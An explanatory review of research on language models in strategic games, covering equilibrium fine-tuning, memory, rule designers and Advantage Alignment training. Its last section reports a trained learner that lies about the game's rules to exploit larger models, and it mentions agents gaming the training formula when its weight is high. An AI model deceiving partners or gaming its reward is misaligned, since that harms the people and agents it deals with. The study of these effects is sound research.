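The strategy game used by Kim and colleagues is the closest comparison, because it also tests play with allies and against several opponents. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of eight models, won every duel against the weakest built-in program and 30% of duels against the strongest. When it fought on the smaller of two teams or against three rivals at once, it won at most 20% of games, even at the easiest level. People using the same interface won at least 70% at every level. Slow reactions do not explain the gap, because the game pauses while the model generates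 its next action.

Other results also suggest that recognition and play are separate skills. In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), models wrote game-playing programs based on what they saw. GPT-5.6 Luna was best at perception and Qwen 3.6 Plus at strategy. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents each trained with reinforcement learning on a single game ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where they competed with general models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

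Familiarity may also raise scores on well-known games. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed a model screenshots from three existing benchmarks, and it recognised between two thirds and all of the games. It recognised none of the twelve games they had built themselves. VS-Bench mostly uses established games such as Pong, Hanabi and Overcooked, so a higher score from a newer model could partly reflect knowledge of those games.

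## A framework of fine-tuning, roles, memory and numeric input, tested part by part

VS-Bench tested models as released, and most played badly even when they read the board well. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, tried to improve play by changing the prompt, the memory, the way numbers reach the model, the rules of the game and the model's weights. They then removed or replaced some of these parts to see which mattered. Their players run on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from 2025. Most results appear in charts without exact figures, so often only the direction of an effect is clear.

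### One turn of the game

Each player's prompt opens with four blocks of text:

- **Role:** for example, player A in a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- **Task:** the rules, payoffs and legal actions, as far as this player may know them.
- **Objective:** the outcome to aim for, such as a Nash equilibrium, Pareto efficiency or maximum social welfare.
- **Memory:** notes from earlier games, if the game is repeated.

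The model then thinks through possible scenarios, exchanges messages with the other player if the game allows it, and picks an action from a list. Afterwards it reflects on the result and on what other actions would have led to. In repeated games it also writes a short summary to use later, a step that Huh and Mohapatra call recall.

In the objective block, Huh and Mohapatra mostly tell their models to reach a Nash equilibrium rather than maximise their own points. Their main measure is therefore how well a model follows that instruction, not how well it does for itself.

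The memory uses retrieval-augmented generation. A program cuts the stored text into overlapping chunks and uses a small embedding model to turn each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a new game starts, the program does the same with the current prompt and adds the stored chunks with the most similar vectors to the prompt. Each player has its own database, so a player can retrieve only its own experience. Huh and Mohapatra also fine-tune the embedding model so that it ranks chunks that help with the decision above chunks that merely use similar words.

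A separate language model acts as the rule designer. It reads every player's prompt, including private information, and can add a statement to one player's prompt or to all prompts, or change the number of communication rounds. It cannot change the payoffs.

### Two ways to feed in numbers

Language models normally read a number as one or more pieces of text. According to *DriveCode* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), this obscures the number's size. How much this matters depends on the task. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models compared and sorted numbers almost perfectly and added them well. Multiplying and dividing numbers with up to 15 digits was much harder, and models that did well on the hard calculations used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens of reasoning for each one.

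Huh and Mohapatra built a module that encodes numeric observations, actions and rewards as vectors. They tried two ways of passing these vectors to the language model. One uses soft tokens, which *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) defines as continuous vectors inserted into the model's input without a vocabulary lookup. The model processes them alongside the words, and its architecture stays the same. The other uses cross-attention, which adds layers that let the model draw on the encoded numbers while it processes the text.

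Cross-attention made Gemma's training unstable, so Huh and Mohapatra tested it on Llama 3.2 11B, which already has cross-attention layers for images. It did worse there than soft tokens did on Gemma. Because the two methods were tested on different language models, this is weak evidence against cross-attention.

Soft tokens depend on a good encoding. One simple scheme multiplies a fixed vector by the number. Kreitner and colleagues find that this works only for a narrow range of values, because language models repeatedly rescale their internal vectors, which removes much of the information about size. Encoding a number as sines and cosines of several frequencies avoids this problem and makes addition easy to learn, but not multiplication. Wang and colleagues instead pass each number through a small trained network, and report that this predicts a car's path and controls better than the methods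 they compared it to.

### Three kinds of training signal

All players share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. Huh and Mohapatra train low-rank adapters for the language model, together with the embedding model and the number module.

The first signal is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Some questions test the rules, such as what payoff the other player gets from a given pair of actions. Others state the other player's action and ask for the reply that the target equilibrium prescribes. A similar check penalises badly formatted answers.

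The second signal consists of ratings from language models. An untuned copy of Gemma reads all the players' prompts and rates each player's behaviour from 0 to 10. The players also rate one another, using only what they can see. GRPO turns these ratings and the rewards for correct answers into weight updates.

The third signal is a version of Nash mirror descent (Nash-MD), which trains on comparisons between ways of playing.

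Part of the training rewards the model for naming the equilibrium action, so we would expect the tuned model to play it more often in the same games. Such a gain shows that the training works, but it is weak evidence of strategic reasoning that would carry over to unfamiliar games.

### Nash mirror descent and the reference policy

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduces Nash-MD, a method for training chatbots on human preferences. The usual method gives each answer a single score, which cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Munos and colleagues instead train a model to estimate P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′. They treat training as a game between two policies, in which each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. A policy in Nash equilibrium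 wins at least half the time against any other.

Let π be the current policy, μ the reference policy, η the step size and τ the strength of the pull towards the reference. Each update first mixes the two policies:

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).

It then makes answers more likely if they do well against this mixture:

new π(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ m)).

The sign ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. The reference policy appears in the first line and, through m, is also part of the opponent in the second.

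Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and everyone prefers A. The current policy gives A half the time, the reference gives A 20% of the time, η is 1 and τ is 0.1. Mixing lowers A's probability from 50% to 46.5%. Against the mixture, A wins 77% of the time and B 27%, counting a comparison of identical answers as half a win. The second line therefore raises A's probability to 58.9%. Repeated updates settle at 97.4%. If τ were 0.5, they would settle at 40%, and the model would usually give B.

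Munos and colleagues prove that, if the step size shrinks suitably, the KL divergence of the policy from the regularised equilibrium after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy, whereas the no-regret guarantee covers only the average of all policies, so training does not require storing old models. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, not neural networks, and the bound is loose when the pull is weak. At τ = 0.1, the bound takes about 8,000 updates to fall to 0.1.

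For language models, Munos and colleagues use a policy-gradient version. The current model writes an answer y, an approximation of the mixture writes y′, and the update strengthens y in proportion to

P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log[π(y)/μ(y)].

The 1/2 is an advantage baseline and the last term is a KL penalty, so the reference again appears twice. In a text summarisation test judged by a larger model, a mixture with a 12.5% weight on the reference beat pure self-play in 59% of comparisons and a model trained only against the reference in 84%.

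*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that the mixture is hard to sample from exactly. A related method in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) runs mirror descent over the probabilities of a fixed set of sampled answers, without retraining the model.

Huh and Mohapatra apply Nash-MD to joint strategies instead of single answers. A joint strategy in the target set wins against one outside it, and individual criteria such as a player's own payoff can break ties. The "Nash" in the name therefore refers to the contest between joint strategies, not to the game the players are in. If the target were mutual cooperation, the method would train the players to cooperate.

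Huh and Mohapatra apply the Nash-MD and GRPO updates at the same time and leave measuring the effect of each training signal to future work. Their experiments do not compare training with and without regularisation towards the reference policy, so they cannot show what it contributes.

### Five matrix games before and after tuning

The first experiment used five games with no communication, memory or rule designer, and had 16 training runs, with 50 games for each. Tuned players reached a Nash equilibrium much more often than untuned players, who rarely did. In games with two equilibria, the tuned players tended to settle on one. Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, has no equilibrium without randomising. In that game, the tuned players mixed their moves and earned about the same as each other.

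Huh and Mohapatra define the payoffs of the other four games only by their order, a < b < c < d. The table uses 0, 1, 2 and 3 for illustration and leaves out equilibria that require randomising.

| Game | Nash outcomes | Social welfare there | Highest possible | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Chicken | One swerves, the other stays | 4 | 4 | 0 |
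| Stag Hunt | Both hunt the stag, or both hunt hares | 6 or 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both go to the boxing, or both to the ballet | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Nash equilibrium play is a sensible target in Battle of the Sexes, where failing to coordinate is the worst result for both players. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, any untuned pair that missed this target by cooperating was better off than a tuned pair that met it by defecting.

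The study compares only versions of the same system, with no outside baseline such as a larger released model or a standard learning algorithm. A short program that solves two-by-two games would find every equilibrium in the table, so the result shows only that training moved this small model closer to a known answer.

### Chicken, where talk was not enough

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants to stay on course while the other swerves, and the worst result is for both to stay on course. The two equilibria favour different players, so players who agree that one of them should swerve still have to settle which one.

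Tuning alone did not solve this problem. Huh and Mohapatra then added rounds of communication, and the players exchanged coherent messages about reaching an equilibrium but still struggled to act on them. An untuned rule designer also did not solve the problem. The players reached an equilibrium every time only when Huh and Mohapatra also tuned the rule designer, whose changes they described as "surprisingly minimal".

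A statement can be enough here because Chicken needs no enforcement. Suppose the designer announces that A stays and B swerves. If each expects the other to obey, A gets 3 by staying instead of 2 by swerving, and B gets 1 by swerving instead of 0 by staying. Neither gains by disobeying, so the designer works like the mediator in a correlated equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player still gains by defecting after an announcement that both should cooperate.

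Rules tuned for one game can do harm in another. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules found by an automated search with rules that the agents proposed and voted on. Six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, played a public goods game in which the program multiplied the total contributions by m and split the result equally among them. The search ran at m = 1.5 and produced two main rules, which were to contribute all ten tokens and to pay one token to punish anyone who contributed less. The scores below combine productivity, survival and free-riding, with a maximum of about 0.60.

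| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At m = 0.75, every contributed token loses a quarter of its value, but the rules from the search still required full contributions. The agents' own rules did better than no rules at every multiplier, because the agents could observe which game they were playing. However, the agents never proposed punishment in 30 runs across three environments. Huh and Mohapatra's designer can also observe the current game, which should help it adapt, but they tested it only on games it was tuned for.

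A designer could aim for high welfare instead of equilibrium play, for example by adding a mediator. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of 1,535 games tested on six models, adding a mediator raised the average score for socially desirable outcomes by 0.31, from 0.62.

### Untuned opponents, other training runs and conflicting goals

In another Matching Pennies experiment, Huh and Mohapatra tuned only player A, both to maximise its own payoff and to reach equilibrium. Player B was an untuned Gemma that did not learn. After two rounds of communication per game, A earned considerably more than B on average.

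In equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. If B chooses heads 60% of the time and A wins when the coins match, A gains an average of 0.2 points a game by always choosing heads, and B loses the same amount. Always choosing heads is A's best reply to B, but it is not equilibrium play, because an opponent that noticed the pattern would win every game. The experiment shows that an agent can learn through training to find and exploit a fixed opponent's habits, but not that A would beat an opponent that was also learning.

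Huh and Mohapatra also tested cross-play between players from separate training runs, and these players still reached their targets. Tuned players paired with untuned ones did too, which was more surprising because untuned pairs had rarely reached equilibrium in the first experiment.

However, all these pairs could exchange two rounds of messages, and in Chicken they also received the statements from the tuned rule designer. Players from two training runs might have learned opposite conventions, for example that A chooses the event in Battle of the Sexes or that B does, and the messages could let them agree on one before they play. The results therefore support the claim that cross-play works when players can communicate. A test without messages would show whether the conventions themselves match.

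In the last of these experiments, one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma aimed for a Pareto-efficient outcome and the other for the Nash equilibrium. No single outcome satisfies both goals. The players' messages showed distrust, although neither was trying to deceive the other. With fine-tuned players alone, play leaned towards mutual defection, but with a fine-tuned rule designer as well, it settled on mutual cooperation. This gave both players higher payoffs than mutual defection but did not meet the second player's stated goal.

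The designer could not change the payoffs, so it could not have made cooperation an equilibrium. Its statements may just have given the players information. The designer can see both players' goals, and Huh and Mohapatra found similar cooperation without a designer when each player's prompt revealed the other's goal. Either way, the players cooperated because of what was in their prompts.

### Memory in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

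To test memory, Huh and Mohapatra used a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated either exactly five times or a random three to six times. They compared four versions over eight training runs with 16 trials each:

- **Reflex:** no memory of earlier rounds.
- **Cumulative:** the full text of all earlier rounds stays in the prompt.
- **Full retrieval:** the database stores the full text, and the program retrieves parts of it.
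- **Recall:** the database stores only the model's short summaries.

The three versions with memory reached the Nash equilibrium about equally often, and more often than the reflex version. The recall version needed much less text than the cumulative version. The players mentioned tit-for-tat and grim trigger in their reasoning but did not visibly use either.

The target was again mutual defection. By backward induction, this is the equilibrium path whether the game has exactly five rounds or between three and six, if the players know that six is the maximum. A player that always defects needs no memory, so the reflex version's lower score cannot come from a lack of information about the opponent. The retrieved notes may instead have helped by repeating the model's earlier conclusion that it should defect. Memory therefore helped the players settle on mutual defection, which is worse for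 both than mutual cooperation.

With a different goal and horizon, memory can have the opposite effect on the same model. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had untuned copies of Gemma 3 12B play for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each one and instructions to maximise long-term reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemma cooperated in 2.7% of rounds when it could see no earlier rounds and in 100% when it could see between 1 and 80. Without history, this prompt made Gemma defect almost constantly even without tuning, so a comparison with "the untuned model" depends heavily on the prompt.

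More memory can also reduce cooperation. In a trust game, Gemma's cooperation fell from 51.2% when it could see two past rounds to 9.5% when it could see 80. Across seven models and four games, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) reports that even a short memory sharply reduced cooperation among Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that moved around and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours.

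The content of the history seems to matter more than its length. When Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation in the trust game recovered substantially in all five models tested. A recall step also changes the history the model receives, so a summary that focuses on betrayals could have a very different effect from one that omits them. Huh and Mohapatra compared the sizes of summaries and full transcripts but did not vary the summaries' content.

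Fine-tuning can also increase cooperation. Liu and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter for Mistral-7B, another small open model, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game, from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game. The examples were selected for their reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. Still, tuning increased cooperation here and defection in Huh and Mohapatra's study, depending on what the training rewarded or showed.

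Huh and Mohapatra also hid the rules of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so players had to work them out by trial and error. Untuned players with retrieval memory moved only slightly towards equilibrium. Tuned players had an "11.15% higher probability" of playing the equilibrium, which could mean percentage points or a relative increase.

This experiment cannot show whether a model has learned the payoffs or only a habit of defecting. The training rewards equilibrium play, which is always defection here, so a model could improve just by defecting more. Switching to payoffs that make cooperation the better choice, without telling the model, would distinguish the two.

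### The War of Attrition

In a War of Attrition, two players fight over a prize until at least one surrenders. Each round of fighting has a cost for both players, so it is a Markov game whose state includes the elapsed time. In Huh and Mohapatra's main version, the prize is worth 5 to either player. The cost is 2 in the first round and halves every round after that. If both are still fighting at time 30, they must surrender. The players could talk, and their target was a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

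One such equilibrium treats both players alike. Suppose they decide at the same time in each round, and a player who stays pays that round's cost f whatever the other does. As Morgan (2005), in *Supplemental Notes on Wars of Attrition*, explains, costs from earlier rounds do not matter, because the player has lost them either way. From this point on, surrendering is worth 0. Staying costs f and wins the prize with probability p, the chance that the other player surrenders now. If the other player stays, both face the same kind of choice again, and surrendering is still worth 0. A player will randomise only if staying and surrendering are worth the same:

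5p − f = 0, so p = f/5.

The chance of surrender is therefore 0.4 in the first round, 0.2 in the second, 0.1 in the third and so on. The forced ending does not change these chances, because a forced surrender is also worth 0 from that point on.

| Round | Cost of staying | Chance that each surrenders | Social welfare if one surrenders | Social welfare if both surrender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40% | 3 | 0 |
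| 2 | 1 | 20% | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10% | −1.5 | −6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 5% | −2.25 | −7 |

In this equilibrium, about a third of games end in mutual surrender, either because both players choose to surrender in the same round (about 18% of games) or because the game runs to the forced ending (another 15%). Each player's expected payoff is zero, so on average the cost of fighting uses up the value of the prize. In Huh and Mohapatra's own payoffs, the winner does not pay for the final round. The chances of surrender in the first three rounds are then 2/7, 1/6 and 1/11, but about a third of games still end in mutual surrender.

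In other equilibria, one player surrenders at once and the other would never surrender. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, calls these efficient because the players waste nothing on fighting. They never lead to mutual surrender, but they require the players to agree on who gives way, as in Chicken.

Huh and Mohapatra found that untuned players often surrendered at the same time, especially near the end, and that tuning reduced mutual surrender to zero. The tuned players were therefore almost certainly not in the symmetric equilibrium, where both players use the same strategy and the chance of even ten games in a row without a mutual surrender is only about 2%. They had probably learned a different strategy for each seat, which is easy for players that share weights, have different roles in their prompts and can talk.

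Welfare can be low even with zero mutual surrenders. If one player gives up in round 3, the pair gets −1.5, which is worse than the 0 they would get if both gave up immediately. A predictable surrender after a long fight is not an equilibrium, because the loser would have done better by giving up at the start. Games tended to end early even before tuning, which makes the efficient equilibrium a plausible explanation. In a variant with changing costs, mutual surrender also became rarer, but the games lasted longer.

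Some of the improvement may also come from better formatting. When a reply contained no legal action, the program treated it as a decision to continue. If both players kept making formatting errors, they would fight until the forced ending, which counts as a mutual surrender. Since the training penalises bad formatting, it would reduce these cases even if the players' strategies did not change.

### Removing reflection and memory, and adding the number module

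Huh and Mohapatra also used the War of Attrition to test parts of the framework. When they removed either the reflection stage or memory, the tuned model did about as well as the untuned one. The benefit of fine-tuning in this game therefore depended on what else the model had in its prompt.

The reason is less clear, because the equilibrium strategies above depend only on the current round and, in the efficient case, on which player gives way, so they don't require a detailed memory of the war. Reflection and memory might just remind the model of these facts. Huh and Mohapatra say that their retrieval memory operates only in repeated games, but this test used a single war, so it is unclear what they removed. Putting the round number and the agreed loser in every prompt would show whether the model needs anything more.

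Before tuning, the number module made errors more common. This is expected because an untrained module produces vectors that the language model has not been trained to process. After tuning, the module brought "notable improvements", but results varied more and the system was harder to design and train.

The main version of the game is an easy test of the module. Its costs are simple numbers such as 2, 1 and 0.5, and choosing well mostly requires comparing the current cost with the prize times the chance of winning. Kreitner and colleagues found that writing numbers as text causes serious problems mainly in long multiplications and divisions, which this game does not need. The variant with changing costs has less convenient numbers, so it would allow a better comparison between the module and plain text.

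## Reinforcement learning that makes models greedy, and Advantage Alignment as a remedy

Huh and Mohapatra rewarded their players for naming the equilibrium action, and, as expected, the players learned to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Piche and colleagues rewarded models only with the points they earned, and those models became greedy too. In the same study, released in November 2025 and revised in 2026, they adapted Advantage Alignment, a training rule first developed for small neural networks, to teach language models to cooperate without letting greedy players exploit them.

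### The three games

Each game lasts ten rounds in training. The first game is the disguised Prisoner's Dilemma. Players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, depending on its type, and both players can see all the values. In every round, at least one type is worth more to one player than to the other. Each player states how many of each type it wants. If the requests for a type add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the program divides that type in proportion to the requests.

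Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten hats, each worth 10 points to Alice and 1 point to Bob. If Bob asks for none, Alice can take all ten and earn 100 points. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, so Alice earns 50 points and Bob earns 5. Bob's greed gains him 5 points and reduces Alice's score by 50.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and messages. The players divide ten coins, and each holds a hidden card showing rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning card and 1 point to the other, so neither knows what the coins are worth until they talk. Each player sends one message, and then both request coins. The program reveals the cards and requests before the next round, so a player that was cheated can find out and retaliate.

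The two players do best together when both are honest and the one with the winning hand takes every coin. The pair then earns 100 points a round, or 50 each on average, because each player holds the winning hand about half the time. If both always ask for everything, they earn 50 and 5 points, an average of 27.5 each.

### Ordinary training ends in greed

Piche and colleagues first trained models in self-play with a multi-agent version of GRPO. Each player's reward was its own points. They used Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, which are open models from 2024 or 2025 with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

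Every model family ended at the greedy payoff in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all started above that payoff and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models rose above it for a while before falling to it, while Llama and Gemma started low and went straight to greedy play. The trained agents asked for every item in Split No-Comm, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands truthfully, then both asked for all the coins.

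Training could have settled elsewhere. With these payoffs, grim trigger is an equilibrium at any discount factor of at least 0.5, and the Prisoner's Dilemma used 0.9. But the ordinary update discourages defection only if the other player retaliates often enough to lower the defector's payoffs in later rounds. If a model retaliates weakly or erratically, defection earns more, and training makes both copies defect more. Once the other copy mostly defects, cooperating loses a point per round and produces no later gain.

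Researchers had known since the 1990s that simple learning programs end up this way in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike those programs, which started with no habits, language models learn cooperative habits from human text. The experiment shows that models, at least of this size, lost these habits when training rewarded them for their own points.

### Why rewarding the total is not enough

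An obvious remedy is to reward each agent with the sum of both players' payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way earned 49.9 points each, almost the maximum, when they played one another. Against greedy agents they earned only 17.5, while the greedy agents earned 50.6.

An agent that yields with a losing hand and asks for everything with a winning one should average 25 points against a greedy player. These agents scored lower, perhaps because they misread the messages of a partner they had not trained with.

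An agent trained on the summed reward has no incentive to defend itself. Against a player that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating produces a total of 5 points and defecting a total of 2, so the agent keeps cooperating and earns nothing itself. It doesn't meet a persistent exploiter in self-play either, because its copies are also learning to cooperate.

Small networks fail in the same way. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained agents on summed rewards in a similar negotiation game without messages. The agents did well with each other, but they kept cooperating with partners that exploited them.

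With more players, summed rewards can fail even without an exploiter. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), Duque, Ciuca and colleagues trained small networks in a simulated economy where companies could spend money on reducing climate risk. Once there were more than two companies and two investors, agents trained on summed rewards no longer maximised total wealth. Duque and colleagues suspect that a shared reward makes it too hard to tell which agent's action helped. Advantage Alignment kept welfare high as the number of agents grew.

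### Deriving the Advantage Alignment update

An ordinary policy-gradient method changes player 1's weights in the direction

Σ γᵗ A¹ₜ ∇log π¹(aₜ),

where A¹ₜ is player 1's advantage in round t and ∇log π¹(aₜ) is the change in the weights that makes its action aₜ more likely. The formula treats player 2's policy as fixed.

Opponent-shaping methods assume instead that player 2's policy responds to player 1's. That adds a second term,

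Σ γᵗ A¹ₜ ∇log π²(bₜ),

where bₜ is player 2's action and ∇ still refers to changes in player 1's weights. This term changes player 1's behaviour so that player 2 becomes more likely to repeat actions that were good for player 1. LOLA, the first such method, calculates player 2's next training update explicitly, which takes far too much computation for a language model.

Duque and colleagues avoid that calculation by assuming that player 2 prefers actions that pay it more:

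π²(b) ∝ exp(βQ²(b)).

Here Q²(b) is the discounted total reward player 2 can expect after action b, and β sets how strongly the player favours better actions. If we take the logarithm of π² and ignore the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, ∇log π²(bₜ) becomes β∇Q²(bₜ).

Player 1 can raise Q²(bₜ) through its own later moves, by choosing ones that benefit player 2. A move by player 1 in round t can therefore act as a reward for what player 2 did in any earlier round k. The size of the adjustment depends on how good round k was for player 1, which is A¹ₖ, and on how good the present move is for player 2, which is A²ₜ. Adding up the earlier rounds gives the modified advantage:

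A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ, summed over all rounds k before t.

The first term is player 1's ordinary advantage. The sum measures how well the game has gone for player 1 so far, with recent rounds counting most. The update favours moves that help player 2 when the sum is positive and moves that hurt player 2 when it is negative. Training then proceeds as before, with A*ₜ in place of A¹ₜ.

### A two-round example

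Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma above start by cooperating half the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Each expects (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round. If player 1 cooperates in round 2, it gets 1.5 points on average, so its advantage is −0.75. Player 2 gets 4 points on average, an advantage of +1.75.

With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the modified advantage of cooperating in round 2 is

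−0.75 + 0.81 × 1.75 × (player 1's advantage in round 1).

| What happened in round 1 | Player 1's advantage in round 1 | Modified advantage of cooperating in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +0.75 | +0.31 |
| Only player 2 defected | −2.25 | −3.94 |
| Only player 1 defected | +2.75 | +3.15 |
| Both defected | −1.25 | −2.52 |

Training makes cooperation more likely whenever player 2 has just cooperated and less likely whenever it has just defected, which is tit-for-tat from the second round on. The alignment term is zero in the first round because there is no past. But once the other player has learned to reciprocate, cooperating in the first round leads to higher rewards in later ones, so the ordinary term is enough to encourage it.

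The two simpler methods are special cases of the same calculation. With β = 0, the last column is −0.75 in every row, so cooperation declines regardless of history. Training on the summed payoffs adds player 2's advantage at full weight, which gives −0.75 + 1.75 = +1 in every row. Cooperation grows regardless of history, even towards a player that has just defected.

At β = 0.5, the first row of the example falls to −0.22, and training would make mutual cooperation less likely. In longer games, the sum over past rounds can grow larger, so a lower β can be enough. Piche and colleagues used 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split, in each case the smallest value they tried that reliably led away from greedy play. When β was too large, agents could exploit the formula. The product of two negative advantages is positive, so an agent could increase the alignment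 term by doing badly and making the other player do badly too.

Advantage Alignment does not make mutual defection unstable. Duque and colleagues prove that the alignment term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, and constant mutual defection is one. If both agents always defect, every game is the same, all advantages are zero and the agents learn nothing. The method therefore has to steer training away from defection before both agents settle into it.

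In the investment study, Duque and colleagues offer one explanation of how Advantage Alignment leads agents to cooperate. Their agents use a second network to estimate the expected result, and early in training this estimate lags behind the agents' improving play. Most advantages are then positive, so the alignment term at first resembles training on summed rewards and pushes the agents towards cooperation. This explanation cannot account for the results with language models, because Piche and colleagues use no such network. They calculate advantages by comparing games with one another, so the advantages average zero within each group.

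### Shared seeds and past opponents

Piche and colleagues use the average return of the other games with the same random seed as their advantage baseline. The shared seed matters most when luck has a large effect on payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, two honest cooperators earn 100 and 0 in a round, depending only on who holds the winning hand. If the program compared games with different hands, the player with the losing hand would often appear to have played badly when it had done exactly the right thing. With a shared seed, every game in the group deals the same hands in the same order, so differences in points come from what the players did. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no random events of its own, so a shared seed removes nothing there. (Other training methods deal with differences between positions by keeping a separate average for each role.)

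The comparison is still rough because, by round 5, one game in the group may be in a cycle of retaliation while another is fully cooperative, yet both count toward the same average. A sensible move in the first game can therefore get a negative advantage because of something that went wrong in round 2.

The other addition is a pool of past opponents. The agent plays half of its games against its current self and half against earlier versions of itself. Without this variety, an agent that begins to defect soon meets only defectors and has no chance to discover that cooperation could work.

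### Results and the removal of each part

With all the parts in place, the agents learned to cooperate in most training runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with a script that always cooperates. They defected against a script that always defects, but lost to it slightly because they cooperated in the first round. Over ten rounds against that script, perfect tit-for-tat would average 0.9 points a round, only 0.1 less than constant defection.

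In a cross-play test in Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues paired Advantage Alignment agents with separately trained greedy agents and with generous agents trained on summed rewards. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with the generous partners and almost always defected against the greedy ones.

Piche and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The table gives one of these results for each game, in points per player per round. The greedy and cooperative payoffs follow from the rules, assuming for Split No-Comm that all permitted combinations of values are equally likely.

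| Game | Both greedy | Full cooperation | Advantage Alignment | Part removed | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 3 | 2.96 | Alignment term | 1.0 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 127.5 | 111 | Pool of past opponents | 83 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 50 | 41 | Shared-seed average | 27 |

Each removal brought the score down to the greedy level, so the alignment term is not enough on its own. The pool is not enough either, since agents that kept it but had β set to zero did not learn to cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports a different result for small sequence models. They learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when they trained against a mixed pool of opponents, but collapsed into mutual defection when they trained only against another learner. That pool included many simple strategies unrelated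 to the learner, which may provide more variety than a learner's own past versions.

The score of 2.96 in the Prisoner's Dilemma also indicates that the agents usually cooperated to the end, since they would have averaged 2.8 if both had cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. A self-interested player that knows which round is last has no reason to cooperate in it. The alignment term still favours cooperation there because it treats a reward in round 10 as an incentive for the other player's moves in rounds 1 to 9. The agents have thus learned something close to keeping a promise, which is not an equilibrium of the ten-round game.

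They also differ in how they forgive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Trust-and-Split, they returned to cooperation once the other player did. In Split No-Comm, the 2025 version of the study describes a strategy closer to grim trigger, in which a single defection could end cooperation for good. In an example from the revised version, the agent punishes for only two rounds and then cooperates again.

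### Training an opponent to exploit the agent

A scripted defector tests only one kind of exploitation. Piche and colleagues therefore froze one player and trained a new learner against it with ordinary GRPO, so that the learner could search for the frozen player's weaknesses.

In Trust-and-Split, the learner found a weakness in GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from 2025. The learner misrepresented the rules of rock-paper-scissors, claiming that its losing hand was the winning one, and asked for most of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted. In the example that Piche and colleagues show, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about the arithmetic and did not consider whether the other player might be lying.

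Such a lie harms the victim much more than it helps the learner. If the victim gives up all ten coins, the learner earns 10 points, compared with zero as an honest cooperator, and the victim loses 100. Lying did not help two greedy agents playing each other, since both ask for everything whatever the messages contain. That may be why they stayed honest in self-play, and it means their honesty was not evidence of good intentions.

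The learner exploited GPT-5 nano in the same way after about 150 training steps. This result comes from a single run because each run cost about $300 in fees. Both targets ran at low reasoning effort, and GPT-5 nano is a small model, so the tests do not show that the best models of 2025 were as easy to exploit, let alone those of 2026.

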